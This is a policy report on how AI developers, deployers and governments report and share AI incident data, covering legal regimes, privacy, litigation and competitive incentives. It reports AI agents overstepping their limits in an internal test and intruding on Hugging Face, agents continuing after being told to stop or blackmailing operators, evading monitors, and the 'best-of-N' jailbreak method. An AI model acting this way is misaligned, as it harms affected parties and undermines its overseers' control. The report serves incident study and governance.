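- report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity;
- send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that;
- describe the chain of events, the model's part in it, the harm, the root cause and the corrective action;
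- keep the records for at least five years.

The staged deadlines let a developer warn the authorities before it understands the cause. The reports' contents are also much closer than California's four items to what an engineer at another company would need. The duty to accept reports from deployers could bring in failures that appear only in deployers' records, although most of these, like the shop's wrong answer about a lamp, would be far too minor to count as serious incidents.

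OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. But GovAI says the EU rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. The EU may therefore have better information than California without other developers learning any more from it.

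Under Article 78(5) of the Act, the European Commission and member states may share confidential information of this kind with authorities outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the US sign such an agreement, because the EU could receive information relevant to American security that no US law requires developers to report. Rival developers would still depend on a regulator to warn them.

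### The US guidance on control incidents

The federal guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 uses a more suitable trigger. Under it, an agent causes a control incident when it significantly oversteps its limits without instruction, whether or not it injures or deceives anyone. The Hugging Face intrusion clearly qualifies, and what the OpenAI team saw in late May, about six weeks earlier, arguably does too.

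The guidance contains ten practices in five stages. The final stage, reporting, has three practices, which are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. None of the headings mentions other developers, who would learn mainly from what became public. The guidance is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them.

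During preparation, developers should define what counts as a control incident or a near miss, decide how to score its severity, and make sure they can stop an agent quickly when either occurs. The agencies note that near misses can expose weaknesses in safeguards. They leave severity scores for future work, so for now two developers could rate the same event differently.

The agencies also advise developers to set up a channel for reports from outsiders. Such a channel might have helped Hugging Face, or the owner of a wiki that agents had filled with messages, but only if they could tell whose agents were responsible.

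The guidance is voluntary, and federal work on sharing is at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the findings of a May meeting that drew more than 400 participants from government, industry and academia. The areas NIST lists for future work include incident information sharing, evidence collection and a clearer division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users. These gaps are closely related. In the lamp case, the shop had the error code and the developer had the model's reasoning, but neither was required to share what it had with the other.

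### Singapore's proposed pilot

At an online meeting involving the European Commission and 22 countries on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that Wong modelled it on aviation because the industry studies near misses as well as accidents. Interested countries would first agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share. They would then test ways to collect and exchange that information securely, and consider a wider scheme only after finding the practical difficulties.

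Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also run into serious failures. A scheme that collected reports from users could catch failures that developers miss. It would also suit a country like Singapore, which uses many models trained elsewhere and has little direct access to their developers' records. However, the proposal is for an exchange between countries and does not specify whether companies would receive anything in return.

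Agreement on categories would itself be a substantial achievement, because current definitions differ. The US agencies class an agent's harmless escape from a test as a control incident, people in aviation would call it a near miss, and California does not require anyone to report it.

Australia has announced a national AI Safety Institute, stronger standards and closer cooperation among regulators. Tsipursky argues in *AI near misses* that the country should also adopt near-miss reporting for AI, as it already has in aviation, healthcare and workplace safety.

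### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI proposes seven changes to reporting rules in the EU and the US states. Most of them match something that went wrong in 2026.

| Recommendation | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | An OpenAI team saw agents online weeks before the attack |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test |
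| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI chose to allow an outside review and controlled which figures appeared |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Volunteers who found agents' messages on wikis often could not tell whose they were |
| Specify which data developers must keep | OpenAI rebuilt a server and erased the agents' messages |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki until outsiders found it |
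| Require plans to fix failures, check that they happen, and share the lessons | Anthropic learned of the danger from a public announcement |

Only the last recommendation deals directly with what other developers get back. The others determine whether there would be anything worth sharing. For instance, an independent investigator could write a version for rivals that left out trade secrets, and would be less likely than the developer to leave out embarrassing facts.

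The Frontier Model Forum would resist the first recommendation. It warns that broad definitions produce so many reports that officials may overlook the serious ones, and that vague definitions lead each company to report different things. It also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, and points out that requiring reports does not give anyone the capacity to respond.

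These are reasonable concerns. The FAA had thousands of records of close encounters near Reagan airport and did not act on them. But the complaint about vagueness applies equally to California's narrow definition, which uses terms such as "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased" risk. A law could take a middle course by using the agencies' definition of a control incident. It could require reports of serious control incidents whether or not they caused harm, and leave near misses, as the agencies define them, to voluntary channels. That would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion without requiring a report every time an agent tried to do something and was blocked.

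The Forum also wants voluntary sharing not to trigger a duty to report. Under SB 53, a conversation between two developers does not in itself create that duty, but it may lead to one. The 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, and a warning from a rival may prompt it to search its records and discover one. If the reporting threshold fell far enough to cover the cases Anthropic found in July, a cautious lawyer could see every such warning as a possible legal burden and advise against searching. A safe harbour could remove the incentive not to search by reducing penalties for a company that searches promptly and reports what it finds. It would work best alongside the rule on keeping data, since a company could otherwise avoid discoveries by deleting its logs.

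### Evidence from nine other industries

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their main finding is that a single system rarely succeeds at both learning from failures and holding companies to account. People report less when they fear a fine, but a regulator that promises never to impose one gives up much of its power. Industries often run separate systems for the two purposes.

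This supports the Forum's wish to keep sharing separate from reporting, but it is not an argument against mandatory reports. Manufacturers' mandatory filings make up an estimated 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. Wei and Heim also cite research by Kesari, who found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the requirement deterred careless practices.

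Healthcare figures show why near misses are useful and why the Forum worries about them. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. If AI had a similar ratio, ten harmful failures a year would come with as many as 3,000 near misses. A pool of engineers could learn a great deal from those, but a small state office might never read them. Wei and Heim report broad agreement that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

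Companies exploit loopholes and unclear thresholds in reporting rules. Some US states did not require notice of a data breach if the stolen data were encrypted, and Kesari found that companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13%. Carmakers avoided handing over documents on safety defects by denying that the defects concerned safety, and one later recalled cars for the same faults. California's fourth category gives a developer several similar ways to avoid reporting, because the developer has to report only if every condition holds.

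NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation has received more than two million reports since 1975, and the FAA generally cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the design in a system also hosted by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. A trusted host and a promise of confidentiality were not enough to secure broad participation. The FAA had involved the industry in the design from the beginning, and it ran some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in AI.

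Persuading companies to join may be easier in AI than in rail, since a few developers handle most of the runs and six large companies already belong to the Forum. Getting them to contribute candidly is harder because they compete closely. Wei and Heim note that developers have been reluctant to release even basic technical details of their models. They also warn that the close cooperation that works in aviation could give AI companies too much influence over their regulator.

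By 2023, 22 US federal agencies had at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, some of them duplicates. Having so many separate requirements makes it hard to combine the data. AI reporting could become similarly fragmented if each state sets its own deadline and form. So far, the shared definition in California, New York and Illinois has limited this problem, but a failure the definition misses, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, goes unreported in all three.

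The study is a limited guide because Wei and Heim chose only US industries with well-established reporting systems and did not assess whether the benefits justified the costs. Failures in those industries are also easier to recognize than failures of AI models. A dam operator can see a leak, but a developer may need weeks of reading traces to decide whether its model deceived anyone.

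## Customer logs: privacy, contracts and liability

Most failures in business customers' logs are too minor to fall under government reporting rules, but a developer cannot freely share the records with a rival. Privacy law limits who may receive them, the customer's contract limits what the developer may keep, and a court can order either company to produce them.

### One trace from a hospital

Suppose a hospital in Rotterdam uses an AI agent to draft the letters that patients take home. For a 58-year-old harbour pilot with a rare clotting disorder, the agent copies the dose of a blood thinner from a two-year-old note instead of the current one. A pharmacist catches the error before the letter goes out. Other hospitals using the model would benefit from knowing about the error, but the agent's log contains the pilot's medical notes and the pharmacist's name.

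The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs one of six lawful bases, such as consent, to use personal data. To use health data, it also needs a specific exception, such as the one for providing care. Under the rule of purpose limitation, a hospital that collected data for one purpose may generally use them for another only if the two purposes are compatible, the patient consents or a law allows it. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, has different rules for transferring the same data.

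| Transfer | Hospital in the EU | Hospital in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital sends the notes to the model | Needs a contract under which the developer acts only on the hospital's instructions | Needs a "business associate agreement" with the developer |
| Developer studies the error | Allowed on the hospital's instructions; for its own purposes, the developer needs its own lawful basis | Allowed as far as the agreement permits |
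| Trace goes to a neutral host | A new purpose, so the sender must justify it or make the trace anonymous | The sender must remove identifiers or, with some exceptions, get the patient's written authorisation |
| Host passes the trace to rival developers | Each recipient that can identify the patient needs its own lawful basis | Allowed if the trace no longer identifies the patient |

While the trace stays with the developer, the law mainly requires the hospital's agreement, not the patient's. Asking patients for consent later would be slow. Under the GDPR they can also withdraw it at any time, so the pool might have to retrieve a trace that several companies had already copied. If the developer is American, the hospital also needs a legal mechanism for sending data outside the EU.

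A bank has similar duties towards its customers, and it cannot share some records even if the customer agrees. For example, US law forbids a bank from revealing that it has reported a suspicious transaction to the authorities. If an AI agent drafts those reports, the bank could not add the agent's traces to a shared pool in any recognisable form.

### Why removing the name often fails

Data are pseudonymous if a code replaces the person's name and someone holds the key. They are anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, only if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used.

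The same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. An EU agency that deals with failing banks had collected comments from people who lost money in one such bank, replaced their names with codes, and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that such comments might not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way to identify the writers. The agency could identify them, so it still had to tell them who would receive their comments. The GDPR may therefore not apply to a host that receives coded traces without the key, but it still applies to the hospital that sends them.

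But in free text, the identifying details are often in the story itself. Rotterdam has few harbour pilots, and probably only one who is 58 and has a rare clotting disorder, so any colleague could recognise him without his name. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, from searches about her town and her relatives. Language models have made this kind of identification much easier. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that GPT-4 could infer details such as location and income from people's Reddit comments with up to 85% accuracy.

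Heavier redaction protects the patient but can make the trace useless. Without the two doses and their dates, an engineer cannot see that the agent chose the older note. To avoid sharing real patient data, the hospital could invent a patient with two conflicting doses and check that the agent makes the same mistake.

### Summaries that no person has to read

Developers can also study patterns without having staff read conversations. Anthropic described an early tool of this kind, Clio, in December 2024. Anthropic's model, Claude, first summarised each conversation, leaving out private details. Software grouped similar summaries and discarded groups that were too small. Claude then wrote a description of each remaining group and checked it for anything private. Analysts saw only the descriptions and the size of each group. Anthropic applied Clio to a million conversations and used it to find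 a network of accounts producing spam.

The minimum group size protects individuals, but it also hides rare failures. If the minimum were 100 conversations, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would appear only after about 100 million, although three cases might justify an investigation. A wrong answer can also go unnoticed in a group with a harmless title, such as "questions about returns".

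The method Sheahan described looks for misbehaviour directly and keeps quotations, which makes its results more useful to engineers but harder to share. Because it needs users' permission, it would normally exclude the hospital's conversations.

Published results cover use more than harm. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organisations and concluded that companies hosting their own models can track how people use them without compromising privacy. But it found that the public still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

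### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts allow

OpenAI and Anthropic offer business customers similar basic terms. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that customers keep their rights to inputs and own the outputs, and that Anthropic may not train models on either. OpenAI also doesn't train on API data by default. The two companies differ more on retention, where Anthropic has special rules for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models.

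| Term | OpenAI's API | Anthropic's Covered Models |
|---|---|---|
| Normal retention | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring, though some features store data until the customer deletes them | At least 30 days |
| Zero retention | With OpenAI's approval | Temporarily, for eligible customers' internal applications |
| Developer's right to change this | May withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, with written notice | May modify or withdraw the temporary arrangement |
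| Who may read stored text | Depends on the option; one keeps it from people unless the law requires otherwise | A small group of approved reviewers, for example when software flags it |

Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule in June 2026, and its *Service Specific Terms* give the rule priority over any earlier promise of zero retention. Many regulated companies could not accept the rule. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that even Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. OpenAI announced in August that it would keep offering zero retention, and Anthropic dropped its requirement about two weeks later.

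Its replacement is a scheme that Anthropic developed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the logs can stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems check them for serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the scheme will be phased in from autumn 2026, with zero retention in the meantime.

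None of these retention rules gives a developer general permission to pass a customer's text to its rivals. The *Service Specific Terms* let Anthropic review data from Covered Models for safety. Customers can also opt in to letting Anthropic use their data for its own products, including training. A hospital that wanted its traces to reach other developers would need a separate clause or have to send the traces itself.

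### What developers miss under zero retention

Some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt until one works. A developer that checks each prompt and immediately discards it may never recognise the attack, because it sees each request in isolation.

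Deletion also prevents developers from searching for a failure they learn about later. If Anthropic had deleted its test records after 30 days, it would have had no record of the April incidents that it found in July 2026. Thirty days is also too short for the lamp case, in which the customer throws the lamp away on day 40.

Customer-held storage solves part of this problem by preserving the text. OpenAI designed its version to detect both attackers and misaligned agents, such as an agent that continues after someone tells it to stop. But an automated search for cyberattacks and stolen passwords is unlikely to detect a wrong dose. When it does find something, the customer holds the evidence. If two hospitals each saw the same failure once, their developer might have only two alerts in the same category.

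Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for zero-retention customers. It can use those results to count what the classifiers flagged, but it can't check whether they were right without the text of the conversations. As more customers choose zero retention, a shared pool of failure data will depend more on contributions from deployers.

### How a candid report becomes evidence

In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Suppose that in March a developer's engineer schedules a repair for July after writing that the company's AI agent sometimes copies outdated doses. In June, that error harms a patient at a US hospital. Her lawyer can use the engineer's message to argue that the developer knew of the danger and kept selling the product. Proof of knowledge can help establish negligence, and a jury that finds conscious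 disregard for safety may award punitive damages.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that the details most useful for preventing another failure, such as what engineers knew and when, are equally useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Sharing reports increases the legal risk because every company that receives one then knows about the fault. If a company's own model has the same fault and it does nothing after receiving the report, the report can be used as evidence against that company.

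Legal privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, and a company usually loses the privilege by sending a privileged document to a competitor. US evidence rules generally bar a plaintiff from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, but that protection does not extend to a report written before the injury.

Keeping no records also carries legal risk. A court can hold a company responsible for dangers it should have discovered, and can penalize it for deleting evidence after a lawsuit becomes likely. A new EU product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they can presume that its product was defective.

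### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The largest known test of these rules for AI logs is the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Other publishers and authors have since brought related claims. The plaintiffs want access to ChatGPT conversations so they can show how often the model reproduces their work.

| Date | Development |
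|---|---|
| May 2025 | The Times asks for 1.4 billion conversations, by OpenAI's account |
| July 2025 | The publishers ask the court for 120 million, and OpenAI offers 20 million |
| October 2025 | OpenAI proposes to hand over only the conversations that match search terms |
| 7 November 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders it to produce all 20 million, without names |
| 5 January 2026 | District Judge Sidney Stein upholds the order |
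| 9 March 2026 | Wang orders OpenAI to produce another 88 million |
| 9 July 2026 | The publishers ask for sanctions against OpenAI |

OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's answers copied articles. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the argument failed because conversations that copy nothing can still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends on how people use ChatGPT in general. The judges also concluded that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access were enough to protect users' privacy.

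The original sample covers December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) noted that it excludes business subscriptions and API traffic, so the hospital's trace would not be in it. But for several months in 2025, an earlier order in the same case required OpenAI to preserve even conversations that users had deleted. That order also covered API logs, unless the customer had zero retention. A court order can therefore override a contractual promise to delete data after 30 days.

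The 88 million additional conversations date from before OpenAI added a filter against copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In the July motion, the publishers accuse OpenAI of hiding its ability to search its logs and deleting billions of them, and they want the judge to tell the jury about the deletions. They also allege that OpenAI had already collected about 78 million anonymised conversations for internal study, and that it redacted the 20 million so heavily that they were unusable (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). No ruling on the motion has been reported. The main question, whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair, was also undecided in early November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York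 Times*.

A failure pool would be an attractive target for the same kind of demand. Its operators would already have found the relevant records, sorted them and removed the names, so they could hardly argue that producing them was too difficult or too invasive. Internal commentary can also come out in litigation. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a message in which the head of ChatGPT wrote that AI products were "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. The Times can now use that message to argue that these products harm its business.

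### The Patient Safety Act

US hospitals had the same fear of lawsuits, and Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, a body that the federal health department lists for this purpose. The organisation collects reports from several hospitals, looks for patterns and advises its members.

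The Act calls the protected material "patient safety work product". Plaintiffs cannot obtain it through discovery or use it as evidence, and it is exempt from public-records requests. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it in identifiable form can be fined. There are narrow exceptions, such as for evidence of a crime when prosecutors cannot reasonably get that evidence elsewhere.

The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or information the hospital keeps separately from its safety reporting. In the dosing case, an American hospital could protect its analysis of why the agent chose the old note, but not the note or the letter. The Act protects only health providers' reports, so the developer's own file on the same error would remain open to discovery.

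A 2019 review by the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable. Hospitals also told the inspectors they were unsure how far the legal protection went.

Courts have disagreed about whether reports that serve two purposes are privileged. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not withhold an incident report that state rules required it to create, though it softened this position two years later. Florida's Supreme Court went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), holding that the federal Act did not override the constitutional right that the state's voters had given patients to see records of medical errors. But in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that documents prepared for a patient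 safety organisation can stay privileged even if the hospital also uses them for another purpose.

AI developers would face the same dispute in any state that requires them to report incidents. A privilege law would have to specify whether an analysis that a developer writes for a pool stays protected if the developer also uses it to prepare its report to the state.

The main objection to such a privilege is that it hides facts from injured people. Its defenders reply that patients lose nothing they would otherwise have had, because they can still get the medical record and hospitals would write fewer candid analyses without protection. That reply is weaker for AI, because a developer may delete a trace after 30 days, while a patient can ask for a medical record years later. Once the trace is deleted, the privileged analysis could be the only surviving account of what the model did. An AI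 version of the Act would therefore need to make contributors preserve the original trace and give injured people access to it.

### What contracts can fix and what needs legislation

| Obstacle | Can a contract remove it? |
|---|---|
| The developer has no permission to share a customer's failures | Yes, with a clause that lists what it may send, to whom and for what use |
| The developer deletes the trace too early | Mostly, if the customer agrees to longer storage of flagged runs and privacy law allows it |
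| A pool member uses a report to train a competing product or attack a rival's reputation | Yes, if the contract includes audits and penalties |
| The trace contains a patient's data | Only in part, since the parties cannot sign away the patient's rights |
| An injured person demands the report in court | No, because that person never signed the contract |
| A regulator uses the report to impose a fine | No, unless the regulator agrees or a law prevents it |

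The 2015 cyber law shields companies that share signs of an attack, but it would not cover a dosing error. Until a legislature protects reports of such errors, contributors can reduce their legal risk by sharing less. The hospital could report only the model version, the type of task, and that a pharmacist caught the agent using an outdated value. This record would seldom identify a patient, and a contract clause would be enough to authorise sharing it, but it could still help a plaintiff prove what the developer knew.

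## Commercial and security risks of revealing failures

A company may keep its failures to itself even when it is legally free to share them, because a failure report mostly benefits other companies while the sender bears the embarrassment. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what the field most needs. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance but sixth in cost-effectiveness.

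### Why two rivals may both withhold

Suppose two developers each decide whether to send the other a year's failure reports. A developer gains $5 million from reading its rival's reports, because it can then prevent the same failures. Sending its own reports costs it $3 million, because some customers learn of the failures and leave. The table shows one developer's result in millions of dollars under four sets of rules, using invented numbers.

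| Rules | Both share | Only the rival shares | Only this developer shares | Neither shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rules | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| Confidential reports, which cut the cost of sharing to 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| A host releases reports only if both contribute | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A duty to contribute, with an expected penalty of 4 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −4 |

Without special rules, a developer does better by withholding failure data, whether or not its rival shares. If the rival shares, withholding earns the developer $5 million instead of $2 million. If the rival withholds, withholding avoids a $3 million loss. Both therefore withhold and gain nothing, although each would gain $2 million if both shared.

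Confidentiality alone does not change this result. Sharing costs less, but withholding still earns 5 instead of 4 when the rival shares.

Reciprocity works better. If a host releases reports only when both developers contribute, neither can benefit from withholding. A developer can still cheat by sending trivial reports and keeping the serious ones, and its rival may not notice, since a developer with little to report may simply have had a good year. Suppose the exchange repeats every year, and each developer stops sharing for good once it catches the other cheating. If b is the yearly benefit, c the cost of sharing and p the chance of catching a cheat in any year, honest sharing pays only if the chance that the exchange would otherwise last another year is at least:

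c / (c + p × (b − c))

This chance would have to be 60% if cheating were always discovered, and 94% if it were discovered only one year in ten. Few companies could be that confident about a voluntary scheme. Confidentiality would lower the 94% to 71%, so it helps more when combined with reciprocity than on its own.

A duty to contribute makes sharing the better choice if the expected penalty for withholding exceeds the $3 million cost of sharing. If auditors caught one offender in four, the penalty would have to be $16 million to produce the expected penalty of $4 million in the table. A duty to contribute can also discourage developers from searching for failures, as a duty to report to government can.

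In practice, developers also differ in how well they monitor failures. One with excellent monitoring has more to reveal and less to learn. If sharing cost it $3 million and it gained only $2 million from its rival's reports, it would lose $1 million even when both shared openly. It would keep participating only if confidentiality reduced its costs.

### What companies stand to lose

Some evidence of these motives comes from research that companies have chosen not to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff at the leading developers. One former OpenAI policy researcher found it "much harder" to publish a problem without a solution. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some generative AI papers at Google DeepMind faced a six-month embargo. However, according to the essay, ordinary explanations, such as the time it takes to write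 up results, probably account for most unpublished safety work.

A company that reports a failure risks embarrassment, and a useful report also gives a rival a fix that the company paid to discover. The essay cites interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) in which people in the self-driving car industry regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, with one calling the data "the new gold".

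Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's review of the Hugging Face incident, thinks it is very hard, socially and legally, for rival AI developers to share information privately. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that developers therefore learn about one another's work mainly from published papers and risk reports, which usually lack the practical detail they need.

### When one company's failure hurts its rivals

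Developers have a commercial reason to share failure data, because a serious safety failure at one developer may discredit them all. If ChatGPT makes errors in a spreadsheet, the customer can try Claude instead. But if an AI agent blackmails the company that runs it, other companies cannot easily check whether a different agent is safer, because such failures are rare. They may avoid agents altogether. A developer whose warning prevented such a failure at a rival would therefore protect its own sales too.

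In the payoff example, suppose this protection is worth $2 million to the sender. That would not cover the $3 million cost of sharing open reports, but it would more than cover the $1 million cost of sharing confidential ones. Each developer would therefore gain by sharing confidential reports, whether or not its rival did.

The American nuclear industry is the best-known case of companies acting on this reasoning. Within nine months of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and share lessons from failures. They feared that another accident anywhere could close every plant. But most of them had regional monopolies, so they were unlikely to lose many customers by being candid.

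Hiding a failure can also increase a company's losses, as it did for the self-driving car company Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because regulators believed the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the robotaxi business, while Waymo, its main rival, kept operating and expanded.

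The AI incidents of 2026 affected more than one developer. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, and that many people in the industry came to favour slower development. This is evidence of shared political pressure, but it does not show that customers left one developer because of another's failure. The argument that one developer's failure harms others is probably strongest for rare and frightening failures. It is weak for ordinary errors, like the wrong return period in the lamp case, because a shop can test two chatbots and choose the more accurate one.

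### Windsurf and suppliers that compete with their customers

A deployer has a further reason to withhold data on failures if the developer of its model also sells a competing product. Windsurf, a startup that sold an AI coding assistant, relied on Anthropic's Claude models for some features, while Anthropic sold its own coding assistant, Claude Code.

In April 2025, news emerged that OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf. In early June, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3 capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, with less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Other providers could supply some capacity, but not enough. American Bazaar (2025) noted that competing tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot seemed to have had direct access to the newer Claude 4 models from launch, while Windsurf did not.

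Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was taking over the company. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). The OpenAI deal then collapsed. Another coding company, Cognition, announced in July that it was buying Windsurf. It promised that Windsurf would again have full access to the latest Claude models, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 by 16 July.

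The Windsurf case shows how quickly a developer can act on its commercial interests when a customer depends on it. None of these accounts suggests that Anthropic misused Windsurf's data, and a company understandably may not want to supply a rival. TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) describes many startups as facing the same conflict, because their model suppliers are also their biggest competitors.

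Suppose a startup that builds a coding product on a developer's model has 1,000 traces of failed sessions. The traces would help the developer repair its model, but the developer could also learn from them what the startup's users want, how the startup instructs the model and where its product is weak. The startup could ask for a contract under which the developer uses the traces only for repairs, keeps them from its product teams and gives several months' notice before cutting off access to the model. Keeping the traces from the product teams would slow some repairs, and the startup would have trouble checking that the developer had done it.

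### What a failure record can give away

Sharing a failure before anyone has fixed it can help attackers. Security teams usually deal with this through an embargo, under which recipients keep the report secret until a fix is ready or a deadline passes. Until then, deployers outside the group cannot protect themselves. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each has a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five recipients and 33% with 20. Embargoes are harder to set for AI models than for ordinary software, because removing a weakness may require retraining the model, which can introduce new faults.

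Traces can also expose the deployer's computer systems. An agent that works inside a company's network leaves a record of server names, file locations and sometimes passwords, which an intruder could use to find and access systems. Software can find and remove passwords in a standard format, but it is less likely to detect a sentence explaining that the finance system skips an approval step at weekends, which a thief could exploit. A person can catch that, but only by reading the trace, which takes time and exposes the information to one more reader. As with the hospital's trace, redaction can also hide the cause of the failure, if the agent failed because of the weekend rule.

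The detail in a trace also makes it useful for training a rival's model. Three developers are worried enough about this kind of training, known as distillation, that they already use the Frontier Model Forum to detect it. A long trace shows how a model plans its work, uses tools and recovers from errors. Even a failed run can be useful for training if someone marks where it went wrong. A contract can forbid the recipient from training on traces, but breaches are as hard to detect as they are under the Forum's agreement. The sender could instead supply a short test that reproduces the failure, which reveals much less but may not explain the cause.

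A contributor to a shared pool of failure records could invent failures to waste its rivals' time or damage a competitor's reputation. An attacker posing as a deployer could submit traces designed to teach bad behaviour to any model trained on them. The pool's host can guard against both by rerunning the reported task on the same model version before accepting the record. Reruns take computing time and require access to the model, and they can lead the host to reject honest reports. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 attempts on average, 1,000 reruns have a 37% chance of all succeeding. The host would need about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

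Traces published as a warning may end up in the training data of later models, because developers train models on text from the internet. A later model could then learn the answers to a safety test or how an earlier model evaded a monitor. Some researchers also worry that a model trained on many accounts of AI systems misbehaving will be more likely to misbehave, an effect that Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". Publishers can add a distinctive string of characters to a file so that developers can filter it out of their training data, but this works only if every developer does so and nobody copies the text without the string. Keeping traces private is more reliable, but it prevents independent researchers from studying them.

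### What confidentiality does to outside review

Before it reviewed the Hugging Face incident, METR assessed the danger from AI agents that four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, used internally. It published the assessment in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and stated there that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

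Preparing transcripts for an outside reviewer can reveal failures that a developer's own search missed. Anthropic first searched its cybersecurity tests with an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

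A company's first explanation of a failure may also need correcting. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts criticism of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

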